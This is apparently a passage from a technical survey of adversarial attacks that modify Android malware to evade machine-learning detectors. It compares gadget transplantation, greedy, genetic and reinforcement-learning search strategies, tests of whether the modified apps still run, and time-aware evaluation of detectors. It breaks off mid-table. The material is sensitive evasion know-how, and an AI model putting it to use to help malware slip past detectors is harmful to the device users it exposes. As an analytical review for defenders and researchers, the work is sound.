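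Some of the 913.5 components come from the transplantation software itself. In an example from Scano and colleagues, the attacker wanted to add one web address, but the attack copied the whole class that contained it, including a call that configures a network request. The software also inserted its own placeholder version of Android's TelephonyManager class. Pierazzi and colleagues had already listed inserting such system classes as an error in the software they used. A better tool would lower the count, but it would still have to copy the class around the address.

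The difference was smaller when the attackers could only see the detectors' scores. DroidBreaker modified an average of 337 components on one dataset and 328 on another, compared with 3,817 and 9,317 for AdvDroidZero. DroidBreaker's count was about 40 times higher than in the white-box test, although it had the same kinds of edits available. The settings differed somewhat, because the score-based attack could make up to 300 modifications and faced more detectors. But an attacker who can't see the weights has to include many edits that may be unnecessary. The number of modified components therefore depends on the search strategy as well as the capability set.

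### Choosing by weight

Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two main types of search. A gradient-driven search uses the model to find modifications that lower the score. A problem-driven search starts with random modifications and uses the results to choose later ones. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of feature weights, so an attacker with white-box access can calculate the effect of each gadget.

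Their own attack is gradient-driven. They took the 500 features with the most negative weights and collected up to five gadgets for each. They inserted each gadget into a nearly empty app to find out which features it adds. They discarded gadgets whose features had a positive total weight, because those gadgets would make an app look more malicious.

For each malicious app, the attack then calculates what every gadget would contribute:

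change in score from a gadget = sum of the weights of the features that the gadget adds and the app does not yet have

It sorts the gadgets by this value and selects them in order, largest reduction first, until the predicted score falls below zero. It skips gadgets that would break the limits on new permissions. After selecting the gadgets, it inserts them all into the app at once and checks the real result. This strategy is greedy because it picks the gadget that looks best at each step and never reconsiders a choice.

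A small example with made-up weights shows how it works. The malware has a score of 1.5, and the attacker has three gadgets.

| Gadget | Collected for | Features it adds | Change in score if added alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | p | p (−0.8), q (−0.5), s (+0.3) | −1.0 |
| B | r | r (−0.4), q (−0.5) | −0.9 |
| C | t | t (−0.6) | −0.6 |

Adding A lowers the score to 0.5. B is next in the list, but A has already added q, so B contributes only r and the score falls to 0.1. C then lowers it to −0.5, and the app evades detection. The attack has used three gadgets, although A and C alone would have been enough, with a score of −0.1. Recalculating the contributions after adding A would have moved C ahead of B.

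DroidBreaker's white-box search also ranks edits by their effect on the score, using the matrix described in the previous section. If the detector is nonlinear, an edit's effect depends on the edits already made, so DroidBreaker recalculates the gradient after each step.

### The 2020 experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues tested transplantation with greedy selection on their dataset of about 170,000 apps. They trained an SVM and Sec-SVM on a random 66% of the apps, ignoring their dates. From the remaining apps, they attacked the malware that each classifier detected, which was 5,330 apps for the SVM and 4,108 for Sec-SVM.

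Each attack had a low-confidence version, which stopped as soon as the score fell below zero, and a high-confidence version, which continued until the score was well inside the range of benign apps. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes.

The reported evasion rate was 100% in all four configurations, but it covers only apps whose transplantation raised no tool error. An appendix gives the share of apps without errors:

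| Detector and version | Transplantations without a tool error | Tool errors | Evasion among apps without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, low confidence | 89.5% | 10.5% | 100% |
| SVM, high confidence | 85.0% | 15.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, low confidence | 80.4% | 19.6% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, high confidence | 73.3% | 26.7% | 100% |

If errors count as failed attacks, the success rate lies between 73.3% and 89.5%. The lowest rate is for Sec-SVM in the high-confidence version, with about 3,010 evasive apps out of 4,108. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the errors to bugs in a research prototype, not to a theoretical limit of the attack. That justifies excluding them when testing whether evasion is possible, but an estimate of how much malware an attacker could have converted with this software has to include them.

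Errors were more common in the configurations that required more transplanted code. One known bug prevented the software from writing large APKs for apps that supported old versions of Android. The excluded apps may therefore differ from the others, so the 100% figure may not apply to them.

The attack's design also makes a very high success rate likely. The attacker knows all the weights, and each useful gadget lowers the linear classifier's score. The number of gadgets is unlimited, so the attack fails only if it runs out of permitted gadgets that lower the score. Pierazzi and colleagues found that their collection was large enough for every malicious app they tested. The result therefore depends heavily on the capability set and is weak evidence on whether greedy selection is better than another strategy.

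### Searching with scores

With score access, EvadeDroid adds a randomly chosen gadget, submits the app to the detector, and removes the gadget if the score has not fallen. In the example above, it might try B first, which lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.6. Adding C lowers it to 0.0, which still counts as malware, and adding A lowers it to −0.5. The attack needs three queries because it submits the app after every change.

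AdvDroidZero arranges its modifications in a tree and selects one at each step. After each query, it updates the tree according to the change in score, so that the result influences later choices.

DroidBreaker uses a genetic algorithm when it can see only the detector's scores. It starts with a group of candidates, each of which is a list of edits to the app. It takes the candidate with the lowest malware score, changes some of its edits at random, exchanges others with another candidate, and queries the detector with the new version. It repeats this until a version evades detection or it has used its 40 queries.

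DroidBreaker first reduces the number of edits it has to search through. Without using any queries, it removes edits that would prevent the app from being rebuilt. It then uses six queries, one for each type of component, to find which types affect the score. When Scano and colleagues tested this second step in an attack on APIGraph, it cut the average number of available edits from 14,418 to 3,080, and about two-thirds of the apps evaded detection within ten queries. Without this step, far fewer apps did, and the success rate hardly rose over the last 15 queries. Both versions began with the same edits, so the difference came from the search.

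After ten queries, DroidBreaker's average evasion rate was 96% on an older dataset and 85% on a newer one. AdvDroidZero's was 69% and 11% after ten queries, and 84% and 31% after 40. These rates were measured before any test of whether the modified apps still worked. The two attacks could make different modifications and searched in different ways, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference.

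### A policy learned from labels

EvadeDroid, AdvDroidZero and DroidBreaker's genetic search start from scratch with every app. REPLICANT, which McFadden and colleagues released in August 2026, instead learns a policy from many apps in advance. The policy is a neural network that takes an app's current feature vector and selects the next action. The attacker trains it on a surrogate and can then apply it to malware that was not in its training data.

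At each step, the policy either modifies the app or submits it to the detector. If it modifies the app, a separate part of the network selects a gadget. The detector returns only a label, and the attack succeeds if that label is "benign". The policy can't choose gadgets that would add no new features or would conflict with earlier ones. It also can't submit the same version twice, because the label would be the same.

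McFadden and colleagues train the policy by reinforcement learning. A successful submission earns 100 points, while each gadget and each failed submission costs one point. An attempt ends after 100 steps at the latest. Suppose an app needs four gadgets to evade detection:

- Adding four gadgets and then submitting the app earns 100 − 4 = 96 points.
- Submitting the app after each gadget leads to three failures and earns 100 − 4 − 3 = 93 points.
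- Adding eight gadgets before submitting the app earns 100 − 8 = 92 points.

The policy therefore has a reason to submit the app as soon as it is likely to pass, but not much earlier. Nearly all submissions fail at the start of training, so the policy could learn never to submit. To prevent this, McFadden and colleagues force a submission at every tenth step and give it no reward or penalty.

The policy receives only the feature vector, which a failed submission leaves unchanged. During an attack, the attacker therefore uses the target's labels only to decide when to stop. The choice of the next gadget depends on what the policy learned from the surrogate.

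### Comparing strategies with equal capabilities

To compare strategies, McFadden and colleagues gave all of them except AdvDroidZero the same gadgets: 3,143 for DREBIN's features, 4,804 for APIGraph's and 1,739 for RAMDA's. AdvDroidZero used a set of 662 modifications because it performed worse with the full set. Every attack could make up to 20 queries per app and received only labels from the target. Strategies that need scores took them from the surrogate.

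In the matched comparison, the surrogate and the target were the same type of classifier and used the same features, but they were trained on different apps from the same year. This is the best case for an attacker without access to the target. The table shows the success rates in percent, averaged over the three feature sets and two training years. DeepDrebin and HCC are neural networks, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

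| Target | REPLICANT | Greedy selection (2020) | EvadeDroid | AdvDroidZero | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 99.1 | 99.1 | 84.0 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| Sec-SVM | 98.2 | 98.7 | 73.5 | 53.6 | 54.3 |
| Random forest | 93.3 | 65.8 | 69.9 | 72.1 | 70.7 |
| DeepDrebin | 96.5 | 94.5 | 69.1 | 56.0 | 57.9 |
| RAMDA | 99.9 | 64.5 | 72.0 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| HCC | 98.7 | 96.1 | 85.2 | 79.2 | 81.6 |
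| DRMD | 90.2 | 25.2 | 34.0 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Mean | 96.6 | 77.7 | 69.7 | 61.5 | 62.6 |
| Average queries per app | 3.6 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 10.0 |

The random baseline chooses at random which gadgets to add and when to submit the app. It follows the same rules as REPLICANT, including the one that excludes gadgets that would add nothing or conflict with others, and it evades detection in 62.6% of cases. Other strategies that use the same gadgets should be judged by how much they improve on that rate. REPLICANT's policy improves on it by 34.0 percentage points, greedy selection by 15.1 and EvadeDroid by 7.1.

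Without this baseline, readers can easily credit a new attack's strategy for a gain that came from its gadgets. Suppose an older attack succeeds in 60% of cases, and a new one with a larger collection of gadgets succeeds in 80%. If random choice from the new collection also reaches 80%, the new strategy has contributed nothing, and it would do no better than random choice on the old gadgets either.

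The random-choice baseline also varies greatly between detectors. A success rate of 75% would be worse than random choice against RAMDA, but more than four times the random rate against DRMD. Greedy selection matches REPLICANT against the two linear classifiers, where adding up weights predicts the score well, but it does worse than random choice against the random forest and RAMDA. Greedy selection's high success rate in the 2020 experiment therefore doesn't carry over to other types of classifier, even when the attacker has a matching surrogate.

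AdvDroidZero's 61.5% isn't directly comparable with the random baseline's result because AdvDroidZero has a smaller set of modifications. McFadden and colleagues ran a separate test, with DREBIN's features and one year of training data, to measure the effect of this difference.

| Strategy | 662 modifications | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDroidZero | 51.8% | 34.7% |
| REPLICANT | 76.6% | 95.5% |

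REPLICANT's success rate with its full set of gadgets was 43.7 percentage points higher than AdvDroidZero's with 662 modifications. When both had 662, the difference was 24.8 points, and the other 18.9 came from giving REPLICANT more gadgets. The same extra gadgets lowered AdvDroidZero's success rate by 17.1 points, so a larger set helps only if the strategy can find the useful modifications in it.

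The conditions also favoured some strategies over others. AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid were designed to use the target's scores, but here they had to use a surrogate's. The comparison therefore shows how well they work against a target that returns only labels, not how well they would work with access to its scores.

Learning a policy doesn't guarantee a better result than random choice. McFadden and colleagues adapted five learning-based attacks designed for Windows malware to the same gadgets and rules. In the matched comparison, MEME reached 89.8% and MAB-Malware 85.6%, but the other three reached only 58.4% to 63.9%, about the same as random choice. Those three trained on 1,000 simulated attacks each, while REPLICANT trained on 25,000, so some of REPLICANT's advantage over them may come from longer training rather than its design.

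All these rates are for feature vectors that McFadden and colleagues calculated from the known effects of each gadget. When Scano and colleagues tested transplantation, it changed about four times as many DREBIN features as expected from such estimates. If the same happened with these gadgets, the success rates for finished apps could be higher or lower than these. The strategies could also rank differently, because some insert more gadgets than others.

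## Do the modified apps still work?

A modified app that crashes when opened still counts towards the attack success rate if the detector labels it benign. To find out how much of the evasive malware still works, researchers also need the functional rate, the share of modified apps that pass a stated test of unchanged behaviour.

The share of modified apps that still work depends heavily on the test. Scano and colleagues tested apps modified by ADE, the 2020 attack that edits single components. All 100 apps installed correctly, but only 20 of 50 (40%) ran without a fatal error, and only 8 of 50 (16%) also made the API calls that the original app made.

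### Levels of testing

The table lists the usual tests from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What the tester checks | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild | The modified files form a complete, signed APK | The phone may refuse to install it |
| Install | Android accepts the APK | The app may crash as soon as it opens |
| Launch | The app opens | Faults in parts of the app that have not loaded yet |
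| Logs | The system log shows no fatal error while the app runs | Functions that stop working without a crash |
| API traces | The modified app makes the same monitored API calls as the original | Behaviour that neither run triggered, and calls outside the monitored set |

Scano and colleagues use the term "smoke tests" for checking that an app can be rebuilt and installed, which doesn't involve running it. Pierazzi and colleagues use the term for installing an app and running it on an emulator. A reader who sees that an attack "passed a smoke test" has to check whether the researchers ran the app.

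Launching an app tests only part of it, because Android checks each class's bytecode when it loads the class. If an edit damages the class behind the settings screen, the app may open normally and crash only when somebody opens the settings. Testers therefore send the app input while it runs. Several studies use Monkey, an Android tool that taps and types at random. Random input often reaches little of an app's code. It can also lead the original and modified versions to different screens, so a difference in behaviour may come from the input rather than the modification.

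Malicious code is harder to observe than ordinary features because it often runs as a background service, without opening a screen or writing to the log. If modified spyware no longer uploads the user's contacts but doesn't crash, only the comparison of API traces can reveal the fault, and only if the original uploads contacts during the test. Malware may wait for a reboot, an incoming text message or an instruction from its operator's server. If none of these happens, neither version does anything malicious and their traces match. The traces can also match if the malware detects an emulator and stays inactive in both versions.

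### Why testing cannot prove equivalence

Researchers rely on tests because no algorithm can always tell whether two programs behave identically. Suppose an edit makes an app send one extra message after a certain calculation finishes. The original and edited apps behave identically only if the calculation never finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether two programs behave identically could therefore also tell whether any calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

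Researchers can still prove that a particular kind of modification is harmless. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that transplantation is harmless because the inserted code is wrapped in conditions that are always false, so it never runs. They generated 100 million random conditions of this type, and every one was false.

The argument also assumes that code which never runs can't affect the rest of the app. This assumption can fail because Android checks code when loading it, whether or not the app runs it. When Scano and colleagues repeated the transplantation attack, Android rejected some of the inserted code at startup and the apps crashed. Pierazzi and colleagues' argument covers the design of the attack, so a bug in the software that implements the attack can still break the app.

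### What the developers of attacks tested

Pierazzi and colleagues acknowledge that their automated emulator runs can't explore every path through an app. They describe the runs as a check that they had not fundamentally damaged the app's structure. Their claim that the malicious behaviour survives therefore rests mainly on the always-false conditions.

*Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (2023) went further in testing BagAmmo, the attack that inserts API calls. In its test, 50 pairs of original and modified apps ran on a virtual device, and every pair showed the same behaviour and screens. Log statements placed around the inserted calls showed that the calls never ran. The paper concluded that the modifications had no effect on the malware. The log statements are only indirect evidence for this, because they record what the inserted code did,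 not whether the malicious code still worked.

Two other studies compared records of what the original and modified apps did, and their results differ widely. *DMLDroid* (2025), which proposes a new detector, ran apps on an emulator with Monkey and compared logs of their behaviour. It reports that over 95% of the modified apps kept their malicious behaviour. *PAD* (2023), which also proposes a defence, used Monkey too and counted an app as functional if both versions showed the same activities. It reports that 65 of 89 apps (73%) passed on one dataset and 58 of 84 (69%) on another. Some apps failed because the modification used reflection to hide the name of an API call. These apps check whether the name has changed and deliberately stop with an error if it has. The two studies used different apps, modifications and tests, and any of these could explain the gap between 95% and about 70%.

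Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier attacks and found that none of the evaluations compared API traces. For GenDroid and EAGLE, the developers checked only that the apps could be rebuilt. Scano and colleagues conclude that earlier work systematically overestimates success rates, but their evidence comes from the three earlier attacks whose apps they ran. They also classify the functional rates of five of the ten attacks as high, including those of BagAmmo, GenDroid and EAGLE, without measuring any of them. A weak test leaves an attack's functional rate unknown, so it may still be high.

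### DroidBreaker's re-evaluation

Scano and colleagues tested those three attacks and their own, DroidBreaker, on one physical phone, a OnePlus 6 with Android 11. They avoided emulators because some malware detects them and some of the apps could not be installed on one. For each attack, they normally drew 50 modified apps at random and ran each pair of original and modified apps for four minutes. One program explored the app's screens in a systematic order so that both versions received similar input. A second program recorded calls to selected API functions, such as those for storing data, using the network and passing messages between components.

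A modified app failed the full test if any of these happened:

- The log contained a fatal error.
- One of the API calls inserted by the attack ran.
- A monitored function called by the original app was missing from the modified app's trace.

As published, the trace comparison checks only that every function recorded in the original app also appears in the modified app. This is less strict than requiring the "same API calls", because a modified app can pass even if it makes additional calls, makes them in a different order, or sends different data.

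The table gives the results. Its last column shows 95% Wilson intervals, a standard estimate of sampling error, calculated from the published counts.

| Attack | Rebuilt and installed | No fatal error | Matching API trace | 95% interval for matching traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White-box access** | | | | |
| DroidBreaker | 100/100 | 50/50 | 46/50 | 81–97% |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original software | 4/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0–49% |
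| Pierazzi and colleagues, partly repaired | 100/100 | 0/50 | 0/50 | 0–7% |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after a further repair | 100/100 | 50/50 | 32/50 | 50–76% |
| ADE | 100/100 | 20/50 | 8/50 | 8–29% |
| **Score access** | | | | |
| DroidBreaker | 100/100 | 50/50 | 46/50 (92%) | 81–97% |
| AdvDroidZero | 66/100 | 42/50 | 28/50 (56%) | 42–69% |

The three rows for the transplantation attack show how much a functional rate can depend on software faults. The original software built only 4 of 100 apps against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM. After the first repair, every app installed but none ran, and after the second, all 50 ran, though the idea of the attack hadn't changed. Someone who stopped after the first repair could have wrongly concluded that transplantation always breaks apps.

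For the fully repaired version, Scano and colleagues report 32 matching traces out of 50 in the table but 38 passing apps in the text, and they do not explain the difference. If 32 is correct, the functional rate is 64%, and its interval lies entirely below DroidBreaker's. If 38 is correct, the rate is 76%, and its interval (63% to 86%) overlaps with DroidBreaker's. DroidBreaker has the higher rate either way, but the evidence for a real difference is much weaker with 38.

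Scano and colleagues attribute the remaining mismatches to the always-false conditions. The app still evaluates each condition, even though the code behind it never runs, and they think this can change which calls the app makes. Ordinary variation between runs could also cause mismatches, for example if an app loads an advertisement in one run but not in the next. The procedure runs each original app only once, so it does not measure this variation. The effect is probably small, since only 4 of DroidBreaker's 50 pairs failed for any reason.

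None of those four failures clearly came from DroidBreaker's edits. Two of the apps also failed when Scano and colleagues took them apart and rebuilt them without changing anything. For the other two, the recording software could not capture the complete trace. They still counted all four as non-functional, so 92% may be slightly too low for DroidBreaker. Some traces of apps modified by other attacks may also have been incomplete.

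#### How far the comparison can be trusted

The testers had developed DroidBreaker, one of the competing attacks, so they could fix any faults the test revealed in it, while the developers of the older attacks could not do the same for theirs. The testers did repair the transplantation software, which raised a competitor's result from 0 to 32. However, they ran AdvDroidZero as released, and a repaired version might do better than its 56%. Scano and colleagues trace its failures to missing classes and forbidden access between parts of the app, which they attribute to the way it inserts benign code.

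ADE's result is also hard to compare with the others. Its software produced no working APKs from the datasets used for the other attacks, so Scano and colleagues tested modified apps that ADE's developers had published. These are different malware samples, which may be harder or easier to modify without damage. Still, Scano and colleagues found specific faults in ADE's edits that explain the crashes, so the choice of apps is unlikely to be the main reason for the low rate.

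The apps were tested on only one phone and one version of Android, so they might behave differently elsewhere. Apps that crash on Android 11 may have run on the systems the attack was developed for. This could explain why Pierazzi and colleagues could run their modified apps in 2020, while Scano and colleagues could run none until they had repaired the software twice.

The four-minute runs also cover only part of what the malware can do. The test set for the white-box experiment dates from 2018, and some of that malware may depend on servers that no longer exist. If the original app can't reach its operator, the test can't show whether the modified version would still follow the operator's instructions. A match means the test found no missing calls in the behaviour it triggered, so the true share of modified apps that still work could be lower than the measured share.

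Even so, Scano and colleagues aren't the only ones to find that modified apps often break. *PAD*, by a different team using a different test, reports failure rates of about 30%. *EvadeDroid* (Bostani and Moonsamy, 2021) also cites an earlier attack by Li and colleagues, who tested ten modified apps and reported that five could not run successfully.

### Correcting the success rate

Scano and colleagues adjust their success rates by multiplying the raw ASR by the functional rate:

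share of attacked malware that evades detection and still works ≈ ASR × functional rate

On Scano and colleagues' older dataset, AdvDroidZero had a raw ASR of 84% against DREBIN. Multiplying that by its functional rate of 56% gives 47%, but they print 48%. Most of their adjusted figures for AdvDroidZero fit a functional rate of about 57%, so they may have used the average over the two datasets before rounding it to 28 apps out of 50. This rounding matters far less than the correction itself. DroidBreaker's ASR in the same test falls only from 94% to 86%, so the gap between the attacks grows from 10 percentage points to about 39.

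Multiplying the two rates gives 47%, but this assumes that evasive apps work as often as other modified apps. Without that assumption, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 40% to 56%. Of every 100 attacked apps, 84 evade detection and 56 work. If all 16 detected apps work, only 40 apps both work and evade detection. If every working app evades detection, 56 do both.

The share of evasive apps that still work could be higher or lower than 47%. An attack that stops as soon as the detector classifies an app as benign makes the most changes to the apps that take longest to evade detection. If more changes cause more damage, apps that never evade detection will be broken more often than evasive ones, and 47% is too low. But the functional rate is an average over several detectors. If evading one of them requires unusually large changes, the average will overstate how many apps still work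 after evading that detector.

Researchers can avoid the assumption by testing whether the apps that evade each detector still work. Multiplying the ASR by the share of those apps that work gives the correct result by definition. Testing every evasive app is slow, but a random sample is enough for an estimate.

Only 66 of AdvDroidZero's 100 apps could be rebuilt and installed, but 42 of the 50 apps in the runtime test ran without a fatal error. If those 50 had been chosen at random from the 100, only about 33 of them should have been installable. They probably came mostly from apps that had already passed the installation test, though Scano and colleagues don't say so. If all 50 had, the functional rate for all of AdvDroidZero's apps would be 0.66 × 0.56, or about 37%, and the corrected ASR would be about 31%.

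### Reproducing published attacks

Other researchers can check a functional rate only if they can obtain the attack or its apps. Scano and colleagues report that the developers of five of the ten earlier attacks released their code, and that none released the code for their functionality tests. Pierazzi and colleagues share their code on request through a private repository, which limits misuse but slows independent checks.

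Having an attack's code is often not enough to reproduce it. Scano and colleagues could not get the 2020 transplantation attack to work from its documentation, and they cite a 2023 study of reproducibility in security research in which Olszewski and colleagues had similar problems. Scano and colleagues contacted the developers and tried several configurations. The results depended strongly on which versions of the Android tools and the transplantation software they combined.

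Bostani and Moonsamy had more success with the same software, using it to extract and insert gadgets in their own attack. They also ran the 2020 attack for comparison and reported evasion rates of 99.6% against DREBIN and 94.3% against Sec-SVM, which supports the original claim that the attack evades both detectors. An evasion rate doesn't measure whether an app runs, so these results are consistent with the crashes that Scano and colleagues observed.

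Later checks are easier when developers publish their modified apps as well as their software. Scano and colleagues could test ADE only because its developers had released a collection of modified apps.

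## How does time distort the measured accuracy of a classifier?

DREBIN's 94% detection rate came from a random split, so the test apps dated from the same period as the training apps. A deployed detector has to classify apps that didn't exist when its developers trained it, and it tends to miss more malware as time passes. This decline in detection also affects attack success rates, which normally count only malware that the detector detected before modification.

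### What changes over time

Concept drift is a change over time in the apps, or in how their features relate to maliciousness, that makes a trained classifier less accurate. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, describe it as a difference in distribution between the training data and the data the classifier later receives. They call the resulting loss of performance "time decay". *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) defines concept drift more narrowly, as a change in the relation between the input data and the label.

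Probability notation separates the two meanings. If x is an app's feature vector and y its label, then

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The first factor, p(x), is how common each vector is. It changes if, for example, malware that steals banking passwords replaces malware that sends premium-rate text messages. The second factor, p(y | x), is how likely an app with a given vector is to be malicious. It changes if many benign apps start requesting a permission that mostly malware used to request. The overall share of malware, p(y), can change too, even if malicious and benign apps each look the same as before.

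In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues divide drift into two kinds. Feature-space drift occurs when new apps introduce new features, and data-space drift occurs when the distribution of existing features shifts. If a new version of Android adds an API call, a DREBIN classifier trained earlier ignores it because its feature vector has no position for that call. If malware stops requesting SEND_SMS, the vector still has a position for that permission, but its positive weight no longer helps to detect that malware.

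Malware also comes in families of closely related apps. A random split is likely to put at least one member of every family in the training set, so the classifier has already been trained on a close relative of most of the malware in the test set. After deployment, it also has to classify malware from new families.

### TESSERACT's three rules

Pendlebury and colleagues presented TESSERACT at a security conference in 2019. It is a framework for testing malware classifiers, and it sets three rules:

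1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, such as a month, the benign and malicious apps must come from the same time window.
3. The share of malware in the test set must be close to its share among the apps the detector would meet in use.

Allix et al. and Miller et al. had already proposed the first rule. The second prevents a classifier from learning how old apps are instead of whether they are malicious. For example, if all the benign apps are newer than the malware, a recently introduced API call separates the two classes almost perfectly, though it has nothing to do with malicious behaviour.

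To measure the effect of the rules, Pendlebury and colleagues sampled 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, dated 2014 to 2016, including 12,735 malware apps. They trained DREBIN and MaMaDroid under four arrangements, all with 10% malware. The first was tenfold cross-validation, which randomly splits the apps into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine.

| Arrangement | F1, DREBIN | F1, MaMaDroid |
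|---|---|---|
| Tenfold cross-validation, ignoring dates | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on newer apps, testing on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three rules: training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Following the rules lowered F1 by 0.33 for DREBIN and 0.51 for MaMaDroid. Most of the errors were missed malware. Over the two test years, DREBIN missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 benign ones, while MaMaDroid missed 5,689 and wrongly flagged 274.

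An unrealistically high share of malware can hide almost all of this loss. When malware made up 90% of both the training and test sets, MaMaDroid's F1 was 0.97 in cross-validation and 0.96 when the training apps preceded the test apps. DREBIN's F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.94. A program that labeled every app malicious would score 0.95 on such a test set, with 100% recall and 90% precision. MaMaDroid's original evaluation, which reported an F1 of up to 0.99, used 86% malware.

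### How the share of malware changes precision

Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and flags 5% of benign apps. In a test set of 1,000 apps, half of them malware, it flags 450 malicious and 25 benign apps, so its precision is 450/475, or 94.7%. If only a tenth are malware, it flags 90 malicious and 45 benign apps, and precision falls to 90/135, or 66.7%. The detector has not changed, but there are now more benign apps to misclassify. In general,

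precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)q)

where π is the share of malware, r is recall and q is the false-positive rate.

Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10% malware as a rough average of several estimates. These were about 6% from an industry source, 6% to 10% from Google's 2017 security report, and 18.8% from AndroZoo's metadata. The table applies the formula across that range.

| Share of malware | Malware flagged per 1,000 apps | Benign apps flagged | Precision | F1 |
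|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 94.7% | 0.92 |
| 18.8% | 169 | 41 | 80.6% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 66.7% | 0.77 |
| 6% | 54 | 47 | 53.5% | 0.67 |

The same detector's F1 varies by 0.18 even across the published estimates of the malware share. A study that follows the third rule should therefore state which share it used, and preferably report recall and the false-positive rate, so that readers can calculate precision for any other share.

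The third rule covers only the test set. Developers may train on any mixture, and more malware in training makes the classifier more likely to flag apps. Pendlebury and colleagues used the last four months of the training year to choose the mixture with the highest F1. For DREBIN this was 25% malware, which cut missed malicious apps from 3,851 to 2,815 but raised false alarms from 965 to 2,156.

### Averaging performance over time

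A single F1 for two years of test apps doesn't show whether the detector failed at once or declined slowly. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculate F1 for each month and summarise the monthly values as the area under time (AUT):

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Here f is the metric, xₖ is the k-th test period and N is the number of periods. The formula is the trapezoidal rule: it averages each pair of neighbouring values and then takes the mean of those averages. If F1 is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 in four successive months, the three averages are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.45, and

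AUT = (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.617

The ordinary mean is 0.625. AUT is slightly lower because the first and last months count half as much as the others.

AUT does not show whether a detector is improving or getting worse. The same four values in reverse order also give 0.617, although that detector would be improving. AUT also depends on the length of the test, since a longer test normally includes more drift. In the example, AUT is 0.8 over the first two months. Readers can compare two AUT values only if both cover the same number of months after training. AUT gives each month equal weight, however few apps it contains, so Pendlebury and colleagues suggest periods with at least 1,000 apps.

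Pendlebury and colleagues calculated AUT over 24 months for three classifiers. DREBIN scored 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features, 0.64. MaMaDroid had the highest F1 score in the original papers, and cross-validation on the new apps would have suggested that DREBIN and DeepDrebin were about equal. DREBIN was better for the first few months and DeepDrebin afterwards, so the choice between them depends partly on how often the developers retrain. Pendlebury and colleagues do not conclude that deep learning always ages better.

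Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) published an extended version, also titled *TESSERACT*, with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They kept DREBIN and DeepDrebin but dropped MaMaDroid because it had performed poorly in the earlier study. They again found that performance could fall by up to 50% once they removed the biases. They added case studies of malicious Windows programs and PDF files, where drift was weaker but choosing the training mixture still improved detection. They warn against treating 10% malware as a universal benchmark and advise researchers to reassess the figure regularly, since the share of malware in AndroZoo had fallen to 16.3% by 2023.

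### Why following the rules is not enough

Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, compared two datasets that both follow all three rules. One was released with APIGraph and the other with Transcendent, a method that withholds a classifier's least certain decisions. They trained five detectors on the apps from 2014 and tested them on those from 2015. DREBIN's AUT was 0.90 on the APIGraph dataset and 0.69 on the Transcendent dataset.

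The other four detectors, DeepDrebin, HCC, RAMDA and MalScan, lost nearly the same amount, between 0.21 and 0.23. MalScan measures how central certain API calls are in an app's network of function calls. All five detectors ranked in the same order on both datasets. In this comparison, changing the dataset mattered about as much as replacing the best detector with the worst.

The rules do not specify which date to use for each app, where to collect apps, how to label them or which year to train on. The two datasets differed in several of these choices.

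| | APIGraph dataset | Transcendent dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Apps from 2014 to 2018 | 241,611 | 259,230 |
| Date used | First submission to VirusTotal | Last change to classes.dex |
| Engines required for a malware label | 15 | 4 |
| Main sources of malware | VirusShare (82%) | Google Play (49%), Anzhi (38%) |
| Main source of benign apps | Google Play | Google Play |

Chow and colleagues examined these factors separately, so their results do not show how much of the gap each one explains.

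#### Timestamps

TESSERACT dated apps by when classes.dex was last changed, as AndroZoo's maintainers recommended at the time. Pendlebury and colleagues checked about 25,000 apps, and this date always matched VirusTotal's first-seen date. Chow and colleagues also found little difference between the two, but they classify both as creation dates. They recommend publication dates instead, because an app can circulate long after its developer built it. For older apps, they use the date AndroZoo collected the app. On Google Play, the median difference between that date and publication is five days.

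AndroZoo keeps adding malware with old creation dates, so a researcher who samples "apps from 2015" today gets a different mix of malware families from one who did so in 2018. When Chow and colleagues repeated the Transcendent sampling in 2025, the overlap between families in the training and test years differed clearly from the original. It came closer to the original after they excluded apps that AndroZoo had added since the original sampling.

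Whether apps are dated by creation or collection also affects measured drift, so the same malware can lead to opposite conclusions about how well a detector ages. Chow and colleagues trained five detectors on apps from 2016 and tested them on apps from 2017 and 2018. Performance was stable for all five with creation dates, but declined throughout 2017 and the first half of 2018 with collection dates.

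Collection dates also have faults. AndroZoo collected few apps in its early years, and none of the Transcendent apps entered it in 2015. The five-day difference applies only to Google Play, and more than half of the Transcendent malware comes from other sources. If AndroZoo found some of those apps long after their release, a detector's developers could have had them before the collection date. An app's first submission to VirusTotal at least proves that somebody had it by then.

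#### Markets

If benign apps come from one store and malware from another, a classifier can score well by recognising the store. Chow and colleagues tested this with Google Play and a group of third-party markets. Each training set had 20,000 apps and each test set had 5,000, of which a tenth were normally malware. They ignored dates, so their results show the effect of markets without drift.

| Training apps | Test apps | F1, DREBIN | F1, HCC |
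|---|---|---|---|
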